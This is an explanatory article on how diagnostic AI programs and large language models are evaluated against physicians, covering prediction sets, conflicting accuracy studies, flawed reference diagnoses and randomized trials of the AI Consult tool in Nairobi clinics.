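2. Give each patient a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the true disease. If it gave the true disease 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the program did badly.

3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 18th, because 90% of (19 + 1) is 18. Suppose it is 0.80.

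4. For each new patient, keep every disease that would score 0.80 or less, which means every disease with a probability of at least 20%.

A patient with probabilities of 90% for appendicitis, 8% for nonspecific pain and 2% for an inflamed gallbladder gets a set containing only appendicitis. Another patient, with probabilities of 55%, 40% and 5%, gets a set containing both appendicitis and nonspecific pain, so the physician knows to keep testing.

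If the new patient is the same kind of patient as the other 19, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. In 18 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the true disease at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the program's probabilities are poor, though the sets are then longer.

Statisticians call the assumption exchangeability, which means that the order in which the 20 patients arrived must carry no information. It fails if the ward calibrates the program on winter patients and uses it in summer, if the ward lends the program to the walk-in clinic, or if a new disease appears.

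The method can also choose only from the listed diseases. The pregnant woman with a 90% probability of appendicitis gets a set containing only appendicitis, which is the most confident result the method can give and is probably wrong. If the developers left patients with unlisted diseases out of the calibration, the real coverage on a ward where 2% have such a disease could be as low as 88%. If the developers included these patients, with the maximum score of 1, the overall coverage of 90% would hold, but the sets would still never contain ectopic pregnancy. If more than 10% of patients had an unlisted disease, sets of listed diseases could not cover 90% of patients. Machcha and colleagues could not observe this failure because their exam questions always included the right answer.

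Even with a complete list, the guarantee holds only on average across all patients. A program could meet it while getting every case of gastroenteritis right and missing every ectopic pregnancy. The ward can set a separate threshold for each must-not-miss condition, using only past patients who had it. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 confirmed cases. With fewer, the threshold has to be so loose that every patient's set includes the condition. At the rate in Okada's Kyoto study, three ectopic pregnancies in 740 women, a hospital would have to see about 24,000 women with abdominal pain to find 99 cases. Several hospitals could pool their records, provided that ectopic pregnancy presents similarly in their patients.

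## Measuring accuracy against physicians

In April 2026, two research teams from Harvard-affiliated hospitals published studies that seem to contradict each other. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A related model, o1, did better than two physicians on the records of real emergency patients. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 LLMs on 29 practice cases. Their hospital group, Mass General Brigham, announced in *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that every model had failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time.

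Most of the conflict comes from the scoring. Anyone who compares a program with physicians has to decide which cases to use, how much of each case to reveal, which physicians to recruit, what they may look up, how close an answer has to be to count as correct, and who judges it. These choices can change a score by more than the gap between the program and the physicians. An LLM's score may also be inflated because the cases were in its training data.

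### Why 21 models failed 80% of the time

Rao's team took its cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference known in the US as the Merck Manual. Each case describes a patient's history and examination, followed by a list of possible conditions. In *Chest Pain in a 62-yr-old Man*, for example, the reader has to tick every condition that the findings so far cannot rule out. Later questions cover tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

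The LLMs answered in their own words, and a medical student matched each answer to the manual's options. An answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one.

Under this rule, a question with eight options requires eight correct decisions. If a model judges each option correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all eight right in about 17% of cases (0.8⁸).

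| Accuracy on each option | Fully correct, five options | Fully correct, eight options |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24% | 10% |
| 80% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% | 43% |
| 95% | 77% | 66% |

The eight options are only an illustration, and real errors probably cluster in the harder questions, which would leave more answers fully correct. But the published figures fit the pattern. The models averaged about 75% on the differential questions with partial credit, according to the medical website Peter Attia MD. At 75% accuracy per option, a question with six independent options would have a failure rate of 82%.

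A physician who judged each option with 90% accuracy would fail 57% of questions with eight options. No physicians took the test, and Rao and colleagues write that they did not design the study to compare LLMs with clinicians. The 80% failure rate therefore can't show whether LLMs are better or worse than physicians at this task.

Even with partial credit, the models in the study did worst on differential questions, while they scored about 85 to 95% on final diagnoses and management. Some gap is natural, because the final diagnosis is made after the test results and the differential before them. Rao and colleagues attribute the gap to LLMs settling on a single answer too early. That may be right, but the failure rate is poor evidence for it, because a list with one extra condition counts the same as a list missing one. The manual's answers also depend on its writers' opinion of what a physician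 can safely exclude, and competent physicians would disagree about some of the options.

The models were also tested below their full capability, because Rao and colleagues disabled web search and left extra reasoning off where it was optional.

The failure rate above 80% also makes progress hard to see. Rao, Pang and colleagues (2023) used the same manual in an earlier study, *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, and gave a point for each correct decision. ChatGPT scored 60.3% on differential questions and 76.9% on final diagnoses. Scores on differentials rose from 60% to about 75% between the two studies, though the comparison is rough because they used different numbers of cases.

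### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues also combined a model's accuracy on five kinds of question into one number, the PrIME-LLM score. They plot the accuracies on the five axes of a radar chart, join the points, and divide the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies are a, b, c, d and e, in order around the chart, this works out as:

PrIME-LLM = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5

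The models' scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, while their overall accuracy ranged only from 81% to 90%. Much of the wider spread comes from multiplying accuracies together. A model with 80% accuracy on every axis scores 0.64, and one with 90% scores 0.81. The two measures rank the models in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.98), though the team argues that the wider spread reveals differences that overall accuracy hides.

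The score doesn't always reward balanced performance, although it is meant to. A model that gets 100% on three kinds of question and 50% on the other two also averages 80%. If the two weak kinds are next to each other on the chart, it scores 0.65, slightly more than the perfectly balanced model. If they are apart, it scores 0.60. A hospital that wants to know where a model is weak would learn more from the five separate accuracies.

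### What counts as a correct list

For the 143 journal cases, two internists graded o1-preview's lists on the Bond scale, which runs from 0 to 5. A list earns 5 if it contains the exact diagnosis and 4 if it contains something very close. Brodeur and colleagues report that the correct diagnosis was first on the list in 52% of cases and somewhere on it in 78.3%. In 97.9% of cases, the list included the correct diagnosis or a suggestion that was very close or potentially helpful.

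A longer list of diagnoses is more likely to include the right one. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the text of a critical letter to *Science* by allenlimd, says the prompt set no limit on the number of diagnoses. Across 101 of the cases, the model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 66.3% and among its first ten in 81.2%. The letter treats this gap as a reward for listing many diagnoses rather than for precision.

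A differential is supposed to have several entries, and a physician can test for the disease listed fourth. But every extra entry takes the physician time or money to rule out, so a fair comparison should give physicians and programs the same number of entries. Brodeur's team did this in its emergency experiment by cutting every list to five.

Graders can also disagree. The two internists gave the same Bond score to 84% of the lists for the journal cases but to only 54% of those for emergency patients. Many of the disagreements may have been by a single point, and the graders settled them by discussion. They did not know which lists came from an LLM, and when asked to guess, they nearly always answered that they couldn't tell. Inconsistent grading would therefore have made the comparison less precise without favouring either side.

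### Physicians with and without help

Physicians' scores depend on what they may consult. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (*Nature*, 2025), McDuff and colleagues at Google tested this on 302 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used AMIE, an LLM that they had trained further on medical questions, conversations and notes.

1. Twenty American internists with a median of nine years' experience worked in pairs, and both members of a pair received the same cases.

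2. For each case, both wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without any help.

3. One of them, chosen at random, then revised the list using internet search and standard references. The other could use AMIE as well.

4. A specialist who knew the final diagnosis graded all the lists, along with one from AMIE alone, without knowing who or what had produced them.

| | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis among first ten |
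|---|---|---|
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |
| Physicians, no help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Physicians with search | 24.3% | 44.4% |
| Physicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.7% |

AMIE was 25 percentage points more accurate than unaided physicians, but only 15 points more accurate than physicians who could use search. MAI-DxO's lead shrank similarly once physicians could use references.

AMIE helped physicians more than the final scores show. With AMIE, physicians added the correct diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. With search, they added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. Working back from the final scores gives starting scores of 31% for the physicians who got AMIE and 36% for those who got search. AMIE therefore added about 21 points, compared with 8 for search.

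Nearly all of AMIE's benefit to physicians came from correct diagnoses placed below first on their lists. Physicians with AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 25.2% of cases, compared with 24.3% for those with search. The physicians' lists also got longer, from a median of six entries to eight with AMIE and seven with search. AMIE alone still scored 59.4% when the researchers cut each of its lists to the length of the physician's, so longer lists don't explain its lead.

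McDuff and colleagues mostly used another Google model, Med-PaLM 2, to decide whether an entry matched the correct diagnosis. The specialists were slightly stricter and found the exact diagnosis on 54% of AMIE's lists. All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company. But the physicians could see the images and tables in each case, while AMIE had only the text.

As allenlimd points out, five of the six experiments by Brodeur and colleagues compare the LLM with results from earlier studies, which often had different graders. If the new graders were more generous, the LLM would appear to outperform physicians even if it were no better.

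The comparison also depends on the physicians' level of expertise. A review of 83 studies found no statistically detectable difference between generative AI and physicians overall, but AI did worse than expert physicians. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* that the review rated 76% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Pooling the studies also mixes strong models with weak ones, so the result is weak evidence of how any current LLM performs.

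### Seventy-six emergency patients

In the remaining experiment, Brodeur's team gave an LLM and physicians the same real cases and had the same people grade both. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method. The version published in *Science* dropped the word "superhuman".

The team randomly chose patients whom Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had admitted from its emergency department to a medical ward or intensive care. Two internists read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis.

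Two other internists and the LLM o1 then received the patient's record as it stood at triage (when a nurse first assessed urgency), after the emergency physician's evaluation, and on admission. At each point, they listed the likely diagnoses. A program rewrote the lists in a uniform style, and the internists who had set the final diagnoses graded them. The table shows how many lists had the exact diagnosis or something very close among the first five entries.

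| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 of 76 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

This is the best evidence in the paper, because the cases are real, the records are messy, and nobody chose the patients for being unusual. At triage, o1 was ahead of the better physician by nine patients. By admission, its lead had shrunk to two, which could easily be chance. The two physicians differed from each other by four to seven patients, so the result could have been noticeably different with two other physicians.

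The triage record given to o1 and the physicians included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later notes contained the treating doctors' reasoning and plans, so both had earlier diagnostic work to build on. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient.

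The physicians were also at a disadvantage because they could not see or question the patient, as they could have in the emergency department. They were internists, and emergency physicians might have done better at triage. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency decisions are often about how urgently a patient needs care, where to send them and what to do immediately. An accurate list of diagnoses at triage is useful mainly if it changes one of those decisions, and the study did not measure whether it did.

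### Familiar cases and outdated models

An LLM's training data may include a published case together with its answer. To check for this, Brodeur's team compared o1-preview's results on the journal cases from before and after October 2023, when the model's training data end. The correct diagnosis was on its list in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but with only 34 later cases, the data are compatible even with a true drop of 20 points.

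The team's check also covers only whether the diagnosis was on the list, and the figures for how often it came first look odd. In the 101 cases that allenlimd cites, all from before the autumn of 2023, the model put the correct diagnosis first 67 times. In the full set of 143 it did so about 74 times, which means only about 7 times in the 42 newer cases. Memorized answers could explain this drop, but a different way of grading the 101 cases seems more likely, because the share of lists that contained the diagnosis fell much less, from 81% in the older cases to about 71% in the newer ones.

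Other evidence suggests that memorization explains only a small part of the LLMs' success. On 56 cases that did not overlap with its training data, AMIE's top-ten accuracy was 55.4%, compared with 59.1% on the full set.

Brodeur's team also used six cases from the 1994 comparison of DXplain, QMR, Iliad and Meditel. The cases' owners have never released them, so that no program can learn the answers. Scored on reasoning and next steps as well as diagnosis, o1-preview had a median of 97%, while physicians using ordinary references had 74%. With only six cases, even that gap narrowly missed statistical significance. The emergency records were also private, and o1 did well on them.

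Nearly all the models in these studies are out of date. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and has since replaced both it and o1. This version of AMIE is based on PaLM 2, which Google has also replaced. The newest of the 21 models in Rao's study were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, and all four now have successors. Some of the others, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were already old when the study appeared.

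Newer models have generally done better on the same cases. On 70 of the journal cases, o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. The published figures probably understate what the LLMs of late 2026 can do on such cases. But testing a newer model doesn't correct flaws in how a study compared models with physicians, and accuracy on hard cases is weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary ones.

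### Ordinary complaints

The journal's cases are rare and neatly written up, unlike most of what a physician sees at a first appointment. The difference in base rates can change which diagnosis is more likely. Suppose a patient's findings are 20 times as likely with a rare disease as with a common one, and the common disease is 200 times as frequent in a clinic. The rare disease then has a probability of about 9%, and a sensible physician favors the common one. If the two diseases were equally frequent among a journal's cases, the same findings would give the rare disease a probability of 95%. A physician whose judgment is well suited to the clinic will therefore do badly on the journal's cases. The unaided physicians in the AMIE study listed the correct diagnosis in 33.6% of cases, but that doesn't mean they misdiagnose two thirds of their patients.

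*Diagnostic Accuracy of Differential-Diagnosis Lists Generated by Generative Pretrained Transformer 3 Chatbot*, a 2023 pilot study of common complaints, found that ChatGPT included the correct diagnosis in its top ten in more than 90% of cases. It ranked that diagnosis first in just over half of cases, and physicians did so more often. Top-ten accuracy is too easy a test for common complaints, so the order of the list matters more.

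Nkansah and colleagues made a newer comparison with 150 invented primary-care consultations in Polish. Eight physicians, three of them still in training, had to question a simulated patient and then give a diagnosis and a plan. Four general-purpose LLMs did the same, as did Doctorina, a commercial system for patients built on LLMs. The looser measure in the table also counts the reasonable alternatives listed for each case as correct.

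| | First choice matches the reference diagnosis | Matches the reference diagnosis or a listed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 78.7% |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 85.0% |

Most of the study's authors work for A.I. Doctor Medical Assist, the Cyprus company that makes Doctorina. Doctorina ranked first, but its 3.3-point lead over Kimi K3 could be due to chance. When the team ran Doctorina a second time, its first-choice diagnosis was graded differently in 22 of the 150 cases.

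The results for the other LLMs are more persuasive, because the company had no reason to flatter its competitors. All four beat the physicians on first choices, by 10 to 22 points, but GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini did worse than the physicians on the looser measure. Many of the physicians' answers that were marked wrong were evidently reasonable alternatives, and because the patients were invented, no operation or biopsy could show which answer was right.

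Eight physicians are also too few to represent the profession. Doctorina's lead over individual physicians on the same cases ranged from 6.7 to 46.7 points. The graders assessed the four general-purpose LLMs separately from Doctorina and the physicians, so small differences between the two groups are unreliable.

Developers also ran the tests of AMIE and MAI-DxO. Brodeur's and Rao's teams tested products made by others, although one of Brodeur's co-authors works for Microsoft and another is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. Developers who run a test choose the cases, the prompts and the physicians' working conditions, any of which can favour their system, though their involvement doesn't make the result false. An independent team could settle much of the doubt by repeating the Polish comparison with new cases and more physicians.

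### When the reference diagnosis is wrong

All these scores are valid only if the reference diagnosis is correct. In the journal's cases it usually is, because a pathologist has normally confirmed it. The two internists who set the final diagnoses in Boston worked only from the hospital's records. If the treating doctors mistook a blood clot in the lung for pneumonia and the patient recovered, the record would probably still show pneumonia. In a practice case or an invented consultation, the reference diagnosis is the one the author intended.

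Errors in the reference diagnosis lower the score of anyone who disagrees with them. They can also put two programs in the wrong order. Imagine 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a wrong diagnosis in their records:

- *Program A* ignores the treating doctors' opinions. It is right about 765 of the 900 patients with correct records and 85 of the 100 with wrong ones, a total of 850.

- *Program B* leans on those opinions. It is right about 760 of the 900 and only 40 of the 100, a total of 800, and it repeats the hospital's mistake in another 50.

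An evaluator who trusts the hospital's records would score program A at 76.5%, because its 85 correct answers about the misdiagnosed patients would count as errors. Program B would score 81%, because the 50 cases where it repeated the hospital's mistakes would count as correct. Program A would score 4.5 points lower even though it is the better program.

This risk is greatest when the program can read the treating doctors' conclusions, as o1 and the physicians in Boston could. Having two people independently review the whole record, including follow-up visits, catches some errors but cannot supply the result of a test that nobody ordered.

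Cases that everyone gets wrong are a good place to look for bad reference diagnoses. In the Polish study, all five AI systems missed the reference diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician missed it too. Those seven may just be hard cases, but somebody should check whether each contains enough information to reach the reference diagnosis.

### What average accuracy hides

Average accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have a must-not-miss condition. One program diagnoses 900 patients correctly, including all 20. Another diagnoses 920 correctly but misses 10 of the 20. The second is more accurate, 92% against 90%, but most patients would be safer with the first. Similarly, on the real chest pain records that Wu and colleagues used, the model with the best average score missed 30.2% of the dangerous conditions.

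Brodeur and colleagues tested for dangerous omissions separately, on 18 teaching cases, each with a list of diagnoses that a physician must not miss. From the first description of the patient, o1-preview named a median of 92% of these diagnoses, but in a quarter of the cases it named 62% or fewer. Overall, it was not significantly better than GPT-4, experienced physicians or physicians in training, though with so few cases the study could have missed a moderate improvement. Still, a higher score on the journal's cases does not guarantee fewer dangerous omissions.

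Diagnostic accuracy is also a weak guide to whether a patient would get the right care. In the Polish study, Doctorina named the reference diagnosis in 23 cases where graders rated the tests or treatment it proposed as less than good. In 14 others, it missed the diagnosis but proposed good tests and good treatment. A program that has not determined whether a patient has a heart attack or a torn aorta can still help the patient by ordering the right scan immediately.

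Evaluators can report the miss rate for each dangerous condition, but they need many patients to estimate it reliably. To show with 95% confidence that a program misses fewer than 1% of ectopic pregnancies, they would have to test it on 299 confirmed cases with no misses. That is three times as many as a 99% prediction set requires, so they would again have to pool cases from several hospitals. They would also have to include patients without ectopic pregnancy, because a program that listed it for every woman would never miss a case.

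## Trials with real patients: errors, harm and outcomes

A correct suggestion helps a patient only if a clinician sees it in time, believes it and acts on it, and if treatment can change the course of the disease. Accuracy on written cases doesn't measure any of this. Researchers usually test these steps in stages, starting in settings where a mistake can't hurt anyone.

### From written cases to randomized trials

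| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases | The program reads vignettes or old records | Whether it can name the right disease | Whether it copes with real patients and half-finished notes |
| Silent running | The program reads live records, but nobody treating the patient sees its answers | Its accuracy on local patients at the time of the decision | Whether clinicians would use the answers well |
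| Supervised use | Patients or clinicians use it while a physician watches and can step in | Whether it works in a clinic, and which problems are common | Whether patients do better than they would have without it |
| Randomized trial | Researchers assign patients or clinicians to the program by lot | Whether it changes decisions or health | Rare harms, and results in other places |

In 1971, de Dombal's team at Leeds ran its program without showing doctors the results, so the study could not measure the program's effect on care. The later British trial measured that effect, but only by comparing patients before and after the program was installed. Assigning the program at random rules out many other explanations that such a comparison leaves open.

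Few studies of LLMs in medicine are randomized trials with real patients. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style questions and 1,857 used simulated cases. The remaining 1,048 used data from real patients, but only 19 were prospective randomized trials, or 0.4% of the total. The team used an LLM to sort the studies, so the counts may be slightly off. At least a quarter of the studies had samples smaller than 30.

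### AMIE with 100 patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested supervised use of a version of AMIE that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models without extra medical training. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients with urgent-care appointments at a Boston primary-care clinic typed their history into a chat with AMIE up to five days before the visit. AMIE suggested diagnoses to discuss with their clinician, who received the transcript.

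A physician watched every chat through screen sharing, with instructions to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE might cause harm, or if the patient asked. The physicians never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up three times: to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future.

With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The patients were also a selected group. The clinic had 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study, and only 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. The team excluded people with mental health complaints or a known pregnancy, and anyone whose only device was a phone. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients.

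Eight weeks after the visits, three internists read the charts of the 98 patients who had seen a clinician and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had listed that diagnosis first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75%, and in its top seven in 90%. These are good results for a program that could not examine anyone. But in 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the reference diagnosis was a clinician's opinion, and many of those clinicians had been able to read AMIE's list beforehand. AMIE may therefore have influenced the answers used to score it. Its accuracy was somewhat lower in the 46 cases with a confirming test, though those cases may have been harder.

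Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's differentials about as highly as the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' management plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Because the clinicians had examined the patient and received AMIE's list, the comparison can't show how either would have done alone. The study also had no group of patients who skipped the chat, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care.

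### AI Consult in Nairobi

The fullest evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and handle nearly everything without a physician. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe a program called AI Consult that checks the officers' work as they type:

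1. The officer fills in a field of the patient's record, such as the complaint, the notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the prescription.

2. When the officer moves to another field, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own protocols.

3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow is a bell that the officer can ignore. Red is a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

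In an earlier version, officers had to press a button to get advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. The automatic version at first raised red alerts over every gap in a patient's history, so Penda loosened the criteria to keep officers from dismissing alerts unread.

Penda then gave the tool to about half of its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Independent physicians reviewed the records for errors. The table gives the published reductions in errors and the number of visits with AI Consult needed to avoid one error. The approximate error rates in the last column are calculated from those two figures.

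| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Implied error rate, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% and 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% and 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% and 48% |

A diagnostic error at one visit in three is very high compared with the US estimate of 5% of adult outpatients a year. Some of those errors were surely real, but the reviewers could judge only what the officers had written down, so a poor note about good care would also count as an error. The measured benefit was larger when GPT-4.1 reviewed visits in place of physicians, with 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors. That is a reason for caution about studies that use an LLM as the only judge of another LLM.

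In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All but one of the study's authors worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

### The randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the same tool, AI Consult, with more involvement from outsiders. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use it and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in.

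The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two family physicians from an independent panel judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used AI Consult.

The trial reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one, and an odds ratio below 1 means the odds were lower with AI Consult. For rare events, the odds ratio is nearly the same as the ratio of the two groups' rates.

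| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | panel rating | panel rating | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | panel rating | panel rating | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
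| Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

The panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and its ratings were clearly better with AI Consult. The data on treatment failure are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

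The panel did not attribute any of the serious adverse events to AI Consult. If the panel was right about all of them, the true rate of serious adverse events caused by the tool is probably below one in 1,600 patients. At Penda, which has about 1,000 visits a day, that could still mean up to four a week. The paper's summary calls the tool safe, but its discussion notes that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. The trial also excluded anyone who needed emergency care on arrival, so it provides little evidence about must-not-miss conditions that are obvious on arrival.

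### Why the raw rates and the odds ratio disagree

Treatment failed in more patients with AI Consult than without it, giving an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08. After adjustment, the odds ratio favoured AI Consult.

The likeliest reason is that the two groups went to different clinics. The trial assigned officers by lot, not clinics, and the numbers came out very uneven. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the AI Consult group would look worse even if the tool helped. Two invented clinics show how this can happen:

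| | Failures without AI Consult | Failures with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 20 of 500 (4.0%) | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| Both together | 35 of 2,000 (1.75%) | 49 of 2,000 (2.45%) |

AI Consult does better at each clinic but worse in the total, because most of its patients come from the clinic where more people fail. The trial's statistical model allows for differences between clinics and between officers, so its result is the fairer one. Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal, so this explanation is an inference from the number of patients at each clinic. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, which is consistent with this explanation, but the estimation method pulls each clinic's result towards the average, so the estimates agree more than the raw data would.

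The raw difference is also only eight patients. The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI Consult group and 29 in the other. If the patients who stopped answering the phone did worse than average, the adjusted result makes the tool look slightly better than it was.

### A thousand red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It rated the advice in 918 (92%) as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 as clearly unsafe or inappropriate. By the end of Korom's study, 35% of visits with AI Consult produced a red alert. If the share was similar in the trial, roughly 1.5% of visits, or about 15 a day across Penda's clinics, would have included a red alert with unsafe or inappropriate advice.

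Penda had found no unsafe advice when it audited 100 visits with the earlier version of the tool. The two results don't conflict, because an audit of that size can miss a problem that affects 2% or 3% of answers.

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged their response unjustified in 716. Even if those 716 include every case in which the officer followed the advice fully or not at all, at least 289 remain in which the officer followed part of it and, in the panel's view, should have acted differently. Officers may have had unrecorded reasons in some of these cases, such as a patient who could not pay for a test, but they evidently left a good deal of sound advice unused.

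### How many patients a trial needs

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. A tool that checks notes was never likely to halve the failure rate. For a smaller effect, the standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%:

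n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 10,800

The formula treats every patient as independent, but patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one officer provide less information than 90 patients of different officers. The trial's planners multiplied the sample size by 1.5 to allow for this and assumed they would lose contact with 10% of patients.

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group, if independent | Total, allowing for clustering and losses |
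|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 7,700 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 36,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.68% | 27,700 | 92,000 |

The second row shows roughly the effect that the trial estimated, five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. With the number of patients it had, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The last row assumes that treatment failures fell by 16%, as diagnostic errors did in Korom's study.

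Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still. Detecting a 25% drop from the trial's rate of 0.37% would take about 60,000 patients per group, before allowing for clustering. According to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the trial's co-author Bilal Mateen estimates that showing a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The team considered extending the trial but decided against it.

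### Better notes, similar outcomes

Diagnoses improved on paper without a clear benefit to patients. The trial may have been too small to show one, but there are other possible explanations.

Most of these patients were going to recover anyway. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, another co-author, says that many conditions in primary care clear up by themselves, so even a real improvement in reasoning may barely change the results.

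AI Consult may have improved the notes more than the care, because officers could copy its suggestions into the record and the panel graded the record. The researchers found no improvement in the specific practices they checked, such as the use of antibiotics for fever or the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition, although some of those groups were small. However, spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with AI Consult, which cost $0.04 per patient to run. The team had not planned that analysis in advance, but it suggests that the tool changed at least some prescriptions. A future trial could settle whether care improved by grading only the tests that officers ordered and the drugs they dispensed.

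The comparison group was also better than most. Older computerized reminders and other quality programmes had already raised Penda's adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Penda had introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024, so many officers in the comparison group had probably used it before the trial. In Korom's study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% as officers learned what would trigger one. Officers who kept those habits after losing the tool would have narrowed the gap between the groups. AI Consult might help more at a clinic with lower standards.

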